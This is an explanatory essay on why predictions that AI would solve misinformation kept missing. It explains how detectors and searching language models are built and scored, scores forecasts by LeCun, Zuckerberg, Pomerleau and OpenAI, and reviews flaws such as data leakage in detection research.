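# Why Forecasts That AI Would Solve Misinformation Repeatedly Missed

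## What automated detection has to do

Information integrity is the condition in which people can get accurate information and tell where it comes from. The United Nations, in *From Principles to Practice* (2025), defines it more broadly, as an information ecosystem that gives everyone reliable and accurate information so they can take part in public life and exercise their rights. The OECD adds a variety of sources and ideas to the definition. Many things can damage information integrity, including, according to the UN, the decline of independent journalism. Engineers have mostly worked on the narrower problem of falsehood.

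Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Usage varies, and *Technology-Enabled Disinformation* (Akers, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reserves "misinformation" for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. But a computer often has little more than the post to go on, and the same false sentence can come from someone who is lying or someone who believes it. That is one reason to use a single word for both, as *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) does in its review of 248 papers on automated detection.

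The case for automation is that users publish hundreds of thousands of posts a minute on popular platforms, more than any staff of fact-checkers can read. A detector is a program that sorts content into classes, such as "false" and "not false", or "AI-made" and "not AI-made". Developers train and score it against labels, which are the answers that a person or a procedure assigned to examples. A newer option is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can read, write, search and reason.

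Akers and colleagues, writing up a University of Washington course, were already warning in 2018 that technologists could not just "throw some machine learning at the problem". Part of the difficulty is that there are four problems, and forecasters have often treated them as one.

### Four questions about one post

Suppose an account called Harbour Town News posts a photograph of a street under a metre of water, with the caption "Harbour Town this morning. The council opened the dam gates on purpose." The photograph is genuine, but a press photographer took it six years ago in another country after a storm, and Harbour Town is not flooded.

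The claim is false, and finding that out takes information from outside the post: where the picture first appeared, what the weather was, and what the dam's operator did.

The flood photograph is authentic, so a program that looks for deepfakes (images, video or audio that someone has made or altered with AI to look or sound real) should pass it. A record of the file's origin would not by itself show that the caption is false either. An industry coalition, C2PA, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials, a cryptographic record that travels with a file and documents its history. C2PA (2025) states explicitly that a credential does not establish whether that history is true. A credential might well expose the flood photograph's caption by showing the date, but only to someone who opened it and compared the date with the caption.

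Whether a post breaks a rule depends on the platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has listed misinformation, inauthentic behavior and spam as separate standards, so a post can break one and comply with the others. If a platform removed falsehoods only when they could get somebody hurt, the dam caption might stay up, since it mainly slanders the council. The same photograph with the equally false caption "Evacuate over the east bridge" would have to be removed.

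A post's content cannot show whether the accounts behind it are secretly working together. Facebook explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it takes down information operations because of their behavior, regardless of who runs them or what they post. The policy in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* also applies "agnostic of content or ideology". If Harbour Town News belongs to a resident who fell for an old picture, there is no secret coordination. If one office runs forty accounts that all post the picture within ten minutes, there is, even if the picture is current and the caption accurate. Xiao and Mayer point out that coordinated activity need not be inauthentic (a fan club can plan a posting campaign in the open), and inauthentic activity need not be malicious.

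So a flawless deepfake detector would pass the Harbour Town post, which a flawless fact-checker would reject. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) used real posts of this kind in an experiment. One was a photograph of a 2020 parade for Trump in Amish Ohio, which people reused as evidence that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Another came from a Singapore newspaper story about train fares, and people presented it as a picture of India's metros. Jaidka and colleagues point out that these images contain no manipulation for a detector or a person to find. They rank such images as the most common type of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of AI-made and doctored ones, though the ranking rests on a single website's tally of work by 49 fact-checking organisations.

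In European figures, AI-made material is a minority of what fact-checkers handle. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory, counted 1,361 fact-checks published by 32 organisations in June 2026, of which 210 (15%) concerned content made or altered with AI. Fact-checkers choose which stories to cover, so this share may not hold for all false content online. During a crisis, AI-made material circulates alongside other kinds of misinformation. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a guide for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that much of the viral war imagery was either AI-made or old footage passed off as new.

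### How a trained detector works

The standard method is supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples. Before training, the developer has to choose what the program will sort. Xiao and Mayer found five options in the literature: single claims, whole articles, accounts, networks of accounts, and websites.

To build a detector for false claims, a developer needs a large set of statements with verdicts. Many have used LIAR, a 2017 collection of statements from PolitiFact, whose journalists rate claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". People dispute such verdicts, so the labels are open to dispute too. The developer then turns each statement into numbers. One old method, TF-IDF, counts the words in a text and scales up the counts of words that are rare in other texts. A simple model called logistic regression learns a weight for each word. It multiplies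 each word's weight by its adjusted count, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Neural networks learn their own features from the raw text, but they are also trained by adjusting weights to match the labels.

After training, the developer picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. The developer then tests the detector on examples that were not used in training, because a program can do well on its training set by memorising it.

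The program learns which features went along with the label "false" in its examples, without looking anything up. These features, such as writing style or the age of an account, are proxies. All the article-level detectors that Xiao and Mayer reviewed relied on proxies. In one that they re-examined, every true article in the training data came from the news agency Reuters, so a program could score highly by recognising Reuters' house style.

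Researchers can measure how well a system performs using only a claim's wording. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) does this with claim-only baselines, which receive the claim but no evidence. Wording is little help in judging the Harbour Town caption, because councils do sometimes open dam gates on purpose.

### How developers score it

Suppose the developer tests the detector on 100 posts, 20 of them false.

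| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other posts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Suppose that 20 of 100 items belong to the target class, and a detector flags 24 items, 16 of them correctly. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of target items it catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all items it sorts correctly, here 88%, but a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 80%.

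Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is easy to misjudge. This detector clears nine in ten innocent posts, but a third of its flags are still mistakes because innocent posts far outnumber target ones. Precision falls with the base rate, which is the share of all items that belong to the target class (20% in the table).

If the developer raises the threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer posts but misses more false ones. AUC measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random false post above a random other post. The 100 posts contain 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one false post and one other post. If the false post has the higher score in 1,440 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can have high precision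 in one setting and very low precision in another.

### How a searching language model differs

An LLM can attempt the same job without training on labelled posts, since a user can ask it whether a claim is true. Without search, it has only its training to draw on, which can't include this morning's events in Harbour Town. With search, it works more like a fact-checker.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) gives the full design of one such system, which wrote notes for Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate short corrections to posts. For a post that users have flagged as possibly misleading, the system collects the text, the time of posting, any images or video thumbnails, and whatever the post quotes or replies to. One LLM, Grok-4-fast, searches the web and X for evidence. Another, GPT-5-mini, then determines whether the post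 needs a note. It classified 29.0% of posts as unlikely to be seen as misleading by readers, and another 6.9% as having too little evidence. For the rest, it writes a note with links, and the system checks the web addresses, length and wording before submitting it.

This system either returns a short written argument that a reader can check or abstains, whereas a trained detector returns a score. Recall, precision and the false positive rate apply to its verdicts as to any detector's. AUC needs a score, so it applies only if the LLM also supplies one.

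A checker with more steps can fail in more places. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs of an evidence-based checker, finding sources relevant to a claim and deciding what those sources establish. The researchers ran 293 test claims through a small open model. With a tiny store of evidence the researchers had chosen in advance, the system nearly always found what it needed. With the full collections, about twenty million passages for the Wikipedia claims, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

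The system could also reach the wrong verdict after finding the right evidence. One test claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes this, and the model correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as the verdict. An automatic safeguard caught the mismatch and replaced the verdict with "not enough information", which was also wrong. A stronger model would presumably make this mistake less often, but similar overrides and abstentions that seemed unnecessary also occurred when Pavlíček and colleagues gave fixed sets of evidence to ten models from eight families.

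Of the four questions, search helps most with whether a claim is true. For pictures, Li and Bakker suggest adding reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a photograph and is probably what a human checker would try first on the Harbour Town flood. Without good evidence about where an image came from, an LLM can do harm. EDMO (2026) reported that during the Iran war, X's chatbot Grok told users that real footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. No web search will show who controls forty accounts. Xiao and Mayer note that the lists of known troll accounts that researchers use to train detectors came from long manual investigations, some of which relied on information that was never public.

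### What happens after the flag

A detector only produces an answer, whether it has learned from labels or searches the web, and somebody then has to act on it. A platform can delete the post, attach a warning, or show it to fewer people, as Meta does with Pages that artificially boost their own views.

Community Notes adds another step, because X shows a note publicly only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Over three months, Li and Bakker's system submitted 1,614 notes, and 13% of them were shown publicly, compared with 18% of the human-written notes on the same posts. Quality doesn't seem to explain the gap, since raters who had rated every note on a post scored the LLM's notes slightly higher than the human ones. But the system could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive late and drew fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared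 with 51 for human notes), and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

Even a correction that people see may change little. Jaidka and colleagues showed misleading posts to about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Each person then got no correction, links, an explanation to read, or a conversation about the post with a chatbot. The chatbot's script followed the checks of Sniffer, a detector that had correctly classified 88.4% of items on a standard test of real photographs with mismatched captions. Right after the conversation, the chatbot group was about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the uncorrected group at telling true posts from false ones, the largest gain of the three corrections. A week later, without the chatbot, its advantage had disappeared.

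## The forecasts and how each turned out

Forecasts about AI and misinformation come in three kinds. A tool forecast is a prediction that a program will be able to do some job, such as telling false headlines from true ones. A use forecast is that a platform or a school will adopt the program, and an outcome forecast is that the problem itself will shrink. One kind can come true without the others, since a platform can leave a good detector unused, and people can go on believing falsehoods even when a platform uses one. Most of the well-known statements were tool forecasts, and fairly cautious ones in their original wording, but reporters and politicians often took them as outcome forecasts.

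### Choosing cases without picking only failures

An optimist can fairly object that people remember the forecasts that failed and rarely write about those that came true, such as the forecast that spam filters would work. A collection of quotations that critics chose for having aged badly would look dismal even if most forecasts had come true.

The selection of forecasts scored below is meant to limit hindsight bias. It starts with four occasions that drew press coverage before the outcomes were known: remarks by Facebook's head of AI research in 2016, a bet among machine-learning researchers the same year, Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, and OpenAI's launch of a text detector in 2023. It also includes other claims the same people made about AI and harmful content around then, including those that proved right, and the views of sceptics whom reporters quoted in reply.

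Even with the rule, the number of misses doesn't show how often forecasts about AI fail in general, because all four occasions are American and are remembered partly for what went wrong afterwards. But the rule does stop anyone from scoring a speaker's worst sentence and ignoring the sensible one after it, which matters a good deal in the first case.

### "Either exists or can be developed"

After the US election of November 2016, critics accused Facebook of having helped false stories spread, such as one that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Yann LeCun, who ran the company's AI research lab, told reporters at its headquarters that the technology to filter such stories "either exists or can be developed". The Wall Street Journal published the quotation, as ETCentric noted in *Facebook Considers Artificial Intelligence to Battle Fake News*. LeCun said that deciding whether to deploy the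 technology, which involved trade-offs between filtering, censorship and free expression, "isn't my department".

According to Quartz's *Facebook has the technological capability to fix fake news*, LeCun did not explain how the technology would work or whether it would use AI. Facebook's spokespeople then told reporters that the company had no such tool "gathering dust on a shelf".

The same week, LeCun took a question about fake news at a talk at Carnegie Mellon University. He answered that the problem is "not completely solvable", but that machine learning could probably do some things automatically, and that prototypes of some of them existed. *Facebook's Relationship With Artificial Intelligence and Fake News* (Vanian, 2016) reported this answer on 1 December, along with a milder remark from a press event that Facebook "probably" had some technology that could ease the problem. Someone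 who had read only the "either exists or can be developed" quotation would have thought Facebook had a solution it wasn't using, but the Carnegie Mellon answer would have led them to expect partial tools and a long argument about policy, which is roughly what happened.

LeCun's claim that the technology "exists" was wrong if he meant a working filter, given what Facebook's own spokespeople said. His claim that it "can be developed" is too vague to score because it sets no deadline or standard of accuracy. He did not forecast whether the technology would be used or what effect it would have.

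LeCun's later statements are easier to check. In the autumn of 2017 he told Xconomy that humans would likely always be involved, and that machines with something like common sense might be decades away (*As Facebook Fights Fake News, LeCun Sees Bigger Role for A.I*). In May 2018 he said that AI was "nowhere near being able to solve that problem" (Bloomberg, *AI `Part of the Answer' to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says*, 2018). He was right, and his statement ruled out the strong reading of his 2016 remark within eighteen months.

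LeCun was less cautious about faked media, telling the same conference that he wasn't concerned about people using machine learning to make misleading photos and videos, because AI could also help detect them. Detectors of AI-made images do exist, so he was right, but the claim was weak. His reassurance has not held up well. By June 2026, about one in seven of the fact-checks that EDMO counted dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content.

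### The bet that became the Fake News Challenge

Dean Pomerleau, a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon, made a bet with other machine-learning people on Twitter soon after the 2016 election. Accounts differ on which side he took. Fortis (2017) wrote in *The Fake News Challenge Puts AI to the Test* that Pomerleau bet nobody could build a tool to flag fake news and asked colleagues to prove him wrong. His own descriptions sound like the opposite. He told The Register, in *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017), that he had thought it would be "trivial" to reuse the techniques that catch spam and bogus websites. He told Chan, in *Artificial Intelligence is Going to Destroy Fake News*, that it began as a "casual wager on Twitter" among people who naively thought they could go straight to classifying real and fake news.

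The accounts are consistent if Pomerleau meant the wager as a dare, betting that his colleagues would fail in order to get them to try, while privately expecting the task to be easy. This is only an inference, and it fits poorly with Fortis's description of him as sceptical from the start. The outcome is the same either way, because the contest never produced an automatic judge of truth. Pomerleau has admitted that his expectation was wrong, and if he did bet against the idea, he won the bet.

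The expectation lasted about two months. The contest opened on 1 December 2016. By early February its organisers, Pomerleau and the AI entrepreneur Delip Rao, were calling truth labelling "virtually impossible" with the AI of the day. The Register's *Humanity needs you... to build an AI bot* (2017) listed their reasons:

- There was very little labelled data on real and fake stories.
- What existed was mostly in fact-checkers' archives, under copyright.
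- The material was too varied and unstructured to train on easily.
- People would contest any set of truth labels as biased.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had also criticised the original plan, which called for a yes-or-no judgement on whether each web address was fake.

So the organisers switched to stance detection, in which a program reads a headline and an article and decides whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses it without taking a side, or is unrelated. One headline in the data reads "Hundreds of Palestinians flee floods in Gaza as Israel opens dams". An article that reports that the dams caused the evacuation agrees with the headline, while one built around Israel's statement that the area has no dams disagrees. A program can classify both articles correctly without determining whether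 the dams exist.

The organisers hoped that a future system could use stance to judge truth, provisionally labelling a claim false if several high-credibility outlets ran stories that disagreed with it. They admitted that this was crude. It could also fail when those outlets repeated a false claim. In November 2016 Trump appeared to take credit for persuading Ford not to move jobs to Mexico, which the company had never planned to do, and mainstream outlets at first reported the claim as real. Quartz's *In the fight against fake news, artificial intelligence is waging a battle* used this story to argue that checking against trusted sources would not be enough.

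Registrations for the contest rose from 72 teams to 206 in under two weeks of February 2017, and 50 teams eventually took part. The contest closed in June, and researchers at the security group Talos won. Baird, Sibley and Pan of that team explained that their program took an equal average of the outputs of two models. One was a neural network that took the headline and the article as input. The other was a set of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no rules, and it used features such as the number of words the headline and article share.

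### What the winning score meant

The winning score in the Fake News Challenge was 0.820 out of 1. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) reran the three best programs, reproduced their results, and showed that the scoring formula had overstated how well they performed.

The formula gave a quarter of a point for correctly deciding whether an article was related to the headline, and another three quarters for choosing the right stance when it was. The trouble was that 72.8% of the full set of 75,385 pairs were unrelated, because the organisers had matched headlines with random articles on other topics. The article discussed the headline in 17.7% of pairs, agreed with it in 7.4% and disagreed in 2.0%.

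In a set of 1,000 pairs with those proportions, 728 are unrelated, 177 discussing, 74 agreeing and 20 disagreeing (rounding loses one). A perfect program scores 728 × 0.25 = 182 points on the unrelated pairs and 271 on the related ones, for a total of 453. A program can easily spot the unrelated pairs because they share so few words. If it does that perfectly and answers "discuss" to everything else, it never recognises agreement or disagreement, but it still scores 182 points on the unrelated pairs, 177 on the discussing pairs and 94 × 0.25 = 23.5 on the others. Its total is 382.5 points, or 84% of the maximum. Hanselowski and colleagues put its score in the actual contest at 0.833, which would have won.

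They proposed a different measure, macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

| | Contest score | Macro F1 | F1 on "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos (first place) | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
| Athene (second place) | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| UCL Machine Reading (third place) | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.114 |
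| Always "discuss" if related | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Human raters | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

The winner scored nearly as well as humans on the contest's formula, but it hardly worked at all on "disagree", arguably the answer a fact-checker looking for hoaxes needs most. The programs relied mostly on vocabulary. They treated shared words as a sign that a headline and an article were related, and words like "reports" or "allegedly" as a sign that the article was merely discussing the claim.

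Hanselowski led the Athene team, which finishes first on the new measure, and that is a reason for caution about the revised ranking. The "always discuss" result doesn't raise the same concern, because anyone can check it with arithmetic. The human scores come from only five raters and 200 examples. The raters also agreed poorly once the unrelated pairs were set aside, with a kappa of 0.218, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

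The organisers' fallback forecast, that stance detection would help human fact-checkers, is hard to judge because the contest measured only the accuracy of labels and didn't test whether anyone checked a claim faster.

In a rival contest at about the same time, the journalist Diane Francis and the crowdsourcing company HeroX (2017) set the harder task, offering up to $50,000 for a program that could accurately check fifty claims in a fraction of the time a human would need. When they announced the results in January 2017, they reported shortfalls in the technology.

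### Zuckerberg's five to ten years

On 10 April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked about hate speech while testifying before two Senate committees. He said he was optimistic that within five to ten years the company would have "AI tools that can get into some of the linguistic nuances". He said the tools would flag content to Facebook's systems more accurately, but "today we're just not there on that", Quartz reported the same day.

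Zuckerberg's forecast is about tools and has a deadline, which is rare in this field. Its window runs from April 2023 to April 2028, so in 2026 it is too early to call it a failure. It is also modest, because he promised only that the tools would handle some of the nuances and flag content more accurately than in 2018. He did not promise that software would remove hate speech on its own, or that there would be less of it.

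News reports exaggerated Zuckerberg's forecast almost at once. The Times of Israel reported that he predicted tools to stop hate speech before it spreads. BuzzFeed News, in *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI*, wrote that he thought AI might root out hate speech in five to ten years. Zuckerberg was partly responsible, since he also said he wanted to extend to hate speech the methods that were catching terrorist content early. Even so, the exaggerated versions are forecasts of outcomes, which are much harder to meet.

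On a loose reading, the forecast had nearly come true before its window opened. A month after the hearing, LeCun described machine learning as fairly effective at flagging potential hate speech. He also said the systems could not easily tell hate speech from the same words quoted by a civil rights group to warn people about them, and this would make a better test than anything in the testimony. If Facebook's tools can make that distinction reliably by April 2028 in most of the languages its users write in, the forecast will have come true on any fair reading. Zuckerberg stressed that most users do not write in English. Meta's use of LLMs for moderation in 2026 improves the odds, but a failure would probably show up first in the smaller languages.

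The rest of the testimony is mostly too vague to score. The Washington Post counted about 23 mentions of AI by Zuckerberg in five hours, on subjects from discriminatory advertisements to terrorist propaganda. A researcher pointed out in The Conversation that Zuckerberg was not very specific about what AI would do about fake news. Zuckerberg also said that AI tools would be the scalable way to "root out most of this harmful content". This forecasts an outcome but gives no date and no measure of "most". Even with both, it would be difficult to test, because Facebook was also planning to have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of 2018, and any improvement might have come from them.

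### The claims of success

Zuckerberg's best evidence that AI could do this work was his statement that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, its AI systems flagged 99% before any human saw it. This was a claim about the present, and there is little reason to doubt it as worded. But it is easy to misread, because it doesn't measure recall, the share of all such content on the site that the systems caught. If Facebook removed 100 posts and its software had flagged 99 of them first, the figure would be 99% whether the site held 100 such posts or 10,000.

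Douek (2018) collected the objections in *Zuckerberg's New Hate Speech Plan*. Civil society groups contested the success rate, and a member of Congress told Zuckerberg about terrorist pages that people had found in the week before the hearings. Critics also said the software removed too much, including posts by activists and journalists that could have served as evidence of war crimes. The software succeeded in automating removals, but it missed an unknown number of posts, and some of its mistaken removals were serious.

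AI also had success in detecting fake accounts. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?*, Zuckerberg said that AI had helped find and delete "tens of thousands" of accounts that were trying to influence voters before elections in France, Germany and elsewhere. LeCun said AI already worked against extremist videos and fake accounts. Spam filtering and matching uploads against known files also worked.

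These successes partly answer the optimist's objection, since people at Facebook did forecast automation that worked. They were also right about the order of difficulty, which has held up better than any of the forecast dates. Zuckerberg told the Senate that terrorist propaganda was easier than hate speech, and LeCun said a month later that false news was the hardest problem.

### OpenAI's text detector

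Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, teachers began to worry about students handing in essays written by a chatbot. On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free detector that rated how likely a text was to have been written by AI. OpenAI had built the detector by further training a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI system.

OpenAI published its test results in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). On a difficult set of English texts, the detector correctly flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI had set the threshold high for the public version so that it would flag text as AI-written only when it was very confident.

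If a teacher ran 100 essays through a detector with those error rates, and AI had written 20 of them, the detector would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 7. More than half of the flagged students would be innocent, and about 15 of the AI-written essays would go undetected.

The detector had an AUC of 0.97 on OpenAI's ordinary validation data, but The Decoder reported an AUC of 0.66 on the difficult set. OpenAI's previous detector had scored 0.95 and 0.43 on the same two tests, so on the difficult texts it was slightly worse than guessing at telling human from AI writing.

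OpenAI's claims at launch were modest by the standards of the field. It wrote that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible, that the tool failed on short texts, that users could edit text to evade it, and that it was unclear whether detection had a long-term advantage. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making its systems safer, told Fortune (2023) that the tool "will be wrong sometimes". OpenAI did predict that good detectors could help counter false claims that a human had written a text, in cases such as cheating or automated misinformation campaigns. It released the tool partly to find out whether imperfect detectors were useful.

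OpenAI withdrew its AI text classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low rate of accuracy. The tool counts as a miss, although OpenAI had correctly warned of its limits on the launch page from the first day. It was still unclear whether a better detector could reliably identify AI-written text.

Meanwhile, universities were adopting other detectors. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software, said people had used its AI detector on 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. A forecast that schools would use such tools would have come true in the same half-year that OpenAI concluded its own detector was not accurate enough. Use can also end by choice, as when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025.

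### Whether the sceptics did better

Sceptics were more accurate in the short term. Pomerleau and Rao were right that the AI of 2017 could not automatically label claims as true or false. Lipton was right that the winner of the stance contest would not solve the fake news problem. Richard Socher, then the head of research at Salesforce, argued in late 2016 that news is meant to add to what people know, so a program that found no corroboration for a small outlet's true scoop could wrongly classify it as false. Newer technology has not removed that problem, and Li and Bakker's LLM system still had to abstain on some posts for lack of evidence.

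The organisers of the Fake News Challenge had concluded, in Fortis's paraphrase, that machines are incapable of picking up the subtleties of language. That was a fair description of 2017, but as a general claim it has held up about as badly as Pomerleau's "trivial", because raters on X liked Li and Bakker's LLM notes at least as much as human ones. Pomerleau and Rao also told The Register that a program able to tell right from wrong would take superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can reason across every field as a person does. People disagree about whether the LLMs of 2026 qualify, so this claim can't be scored cleanly, but useful checks on individual claims did not require superintelligence.

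Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, came closest to describing how LLMs with search work in 2026. In the same Quartz article as Socher, he said that a fact-checking AI would need a detailed understanding of the meaning of text, which did not exist yet. The AI would then read many articles from many sources and look for inconsistencies. He gave no date.

Two sceptics answered Zuckerberg directly in BuzzFeed News. Bart Selman, an AI professor at Cornell, said that judging hate speech in context would take sophisticated ethical reasoning and journalistic integrity, and that AI was at least 20 to 30 years away from that. Taken literally, his forecast rules out such a system before 2038, so it is still open. The timeline looks too long given what LLMs can already do with context, although there is no agreed test of journalistic integrity for a machine. Tarleton Gillespie, who studies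 platforms at Microsoft Research, said that "AI likely can't ever do what platforms want it to do". That forecast has no end date, so it can never be confirmed, and it would be hard to refute because he did not say what platforms want.

The article's title has the same weakness, since the claim that Facebook will never "fully" solve its problems with AI is nearly as hard to disprove as the claim that AI will catch "some" nuances. Optimists and sceptics both hedged their forecasts this way, and readers on each side dropped the qualifiers.

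### The scores

| Who and when | Forecast | Kind | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016 | Technology against fake news "exists" | Tool | Miss, if it meant a working filter |
| LeCun, 2016 | Or it "can be developed" | Tool | Too vague: no deadline or standard |
| LeCun, 2016 | Not completely solvable, but machine learning can do parts | Tool | Hit |
| Pomerleau, 2016 | Sorting real from fake news will be "trivial" | Tool | Miss, by his own account |
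| Pomerleau and Rao, 2017 | Truth labelling is "virtually impossible" with current AI | Tool | Hit |
| Pomerleau and Rao, 2017 | It would take superintelligence or general intelligence | Tool | Too vague; probably overreached |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | AI already flags most of the terrorist content Facebook removes | Tool and use | Hit, with recall unknown |
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Tools for some nuances of hate speech in five to ten years | Tool | Open until April 2028; likely hit on its modest wording |
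| Zuckerberg, 2018 | AI will "root out most of this harmful content" | Outcome | Too vague: no date or measure |
| LeCun, 2018 | AI can help detect AI-made images | Tool | Hit, but a weak claim |
| Selman, 2018 | Judging hate speech in context is at least 20 to 30 years away | Tool | Open; looks too long |
| Gillespie, 2018 | AI "likely can't ever" do what platforms want | Tool | Too vague |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Good detectors can help expose AI text passed off as human | Tool | Miss for its own detector, withdrawn after six months |
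| OpenAI, 2023 | The detector will make mistakes, and people can evade it | Tool | Hit |

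## Why high accuracy scores said little

While most of the forecasts were proving wrong, researchers were publishing excellent scores. Xiao and Mayer reviewed 248 papers. Of those that gave performance figures, about 70% claimed over 80% accuracy on at least one task, and some claimed nearly 100%. A reader of these papers alone would have thought the problem was close to solved.

Xiao and Mayer could generally reproduce the scores when they managed to get the code and data. But a detector can score highly by learning a proxy, such as a newspaper's house style, that separates true from false only in its own test data. Even a detector with real skill will look far better in a test where half the items are false than on a platform where one in a thousand is.

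### Faults in the papers

The review covers 248 papers on English text, dating from 2009 to 2024. They were chosen largely by citation count, so these are papers other researchers were building on. Xiao and Mayer checked all of them for what each detector was looking for and how its developers tested it, and read 87 closely for data and methods.

Much of the data was old. About half of the papers on single claims used LIAR or other PolitiFact verdicts. Papers that cite LIAR appeared an average of two years after it. A program that learned its word weights from LIAR has no weight for "Covid".

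Some datasets also contained information that a detector would not have in real use, a fault researchers call leakage. One group trained a detector of disinformation websites on a list in which every real news site was still running but only 34% of the disinformation sites were, so the detector could score well by recognising dead websites. Another group combined articles from 2016 and 2017 with technical data about the same sites from around 2019. In a milder version of the fault, found in 42% of the papers on news articles, researchers trained a detector on articles about one story, such as the Boston Marathon bombing, and tested it on other articles about the same story.

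Labels for whole websites caused a different kind of error. Rating a few hundred news sites takes much less work than checking a million articles, so dataset builders often rate the site and give every article on it the same label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Daily Mail, which has a low rating for factual reporting. In September 2018 the Daily Mail correctly reported that the failed Senate candidate Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The dataset labels the story unreliable, although highly rated sites such as the BBC published very similar stories on the same day.

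Xiao and Mayer also noticed that when researchers tested a detector on both a true-or-false choice and a finer scale, performance fell sharply on the finer scale, and the score they reported was the true-or-false one. Researchers tested fewer than 10% of the detectors on current data and fewer than 5% in a live setting, where performance dropped steeply.

### One classifier, tested again

Xiao and Mayer then ran some of these detectors themselves. For each kind of target, they started with the most-cited paper and worked down the list until they found one with usable code and data. For news articles, this was a 2021 paper by Jamal Abdul Nasir and colleagues, which used a neural network to classify articles as real or fake.

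One method for detecting fake news was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, a popular collection of about 45,000 articles, roughly half of them true. The same method was 52.1% accurate on FA-KES, a collection of 804 articles about the war in Syria. Since 426 of those articles are true, a program that called everything true would have been right about 53% of the time.

They then built their own test, taking 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times in May 2023, on politics, economics, science and entertainment. All 200 were genuine, so labeling every article true would have earned a perfect score, but the classifier scored 0.727 on the Reuters articles and 0.673 on the Times articles.

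Finally, they falsified half of the articles in each set by swapping names, negating verbs and changing statistics, but kept the tone and house style the same. Accuracy fell to about 0.50 on both sets.

| Test | Articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | about 45,000 | 0.995 |
| FA-KES (Syrian war) | 804 | 0.521 |
| Reuters, all genuine | 100 | 0.727 |
| New York Times, all genuine | 100 | 0.673 |
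| Reuters, half falsified | 100 | 0.507 |
| New York Times, half falsified | 100 | 0.492 |

The last two rows are almost exactly what one would expect from a program that ignores the facts. Suppose it labels 73% of Reuters articles true, whether or not someone has tampered with them. If half the articles in a set are false, it correctly labels 73% of the true ones and 27% of the false ones, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

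The fall from 0.995 to about 0.7 is harder to interpret. ISOT's true articles all came from Reuters, so house style probably explains a lot of it. But the Times and Reuters articles were also years newer than the training data, the sets were small, and the classifier did not do significantly better on Reuters than on the Times. Fakes based on Reuters articles are also harder to detect than those from the average hoax site, which probably does not write like Reuters. Style may therefore help catch careless fakes, but the classifier could not tell true reports from false ones, although its score suggested it could.

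The other two re-examined detectors did not do much better. One looked for troll accounts on Reddit using six statistics about each account's activity. Only one of these, how often the account commented on posts that known trolls had commented on, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6 by itself. The detector therefore needs a list of known trolls before it can start. The second detector rated whole news websites using data such as their articles, web traffic and social media accounts. On 11 of 12 test sets, the text alone did about as well as all the data together.

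### What the programs had learned

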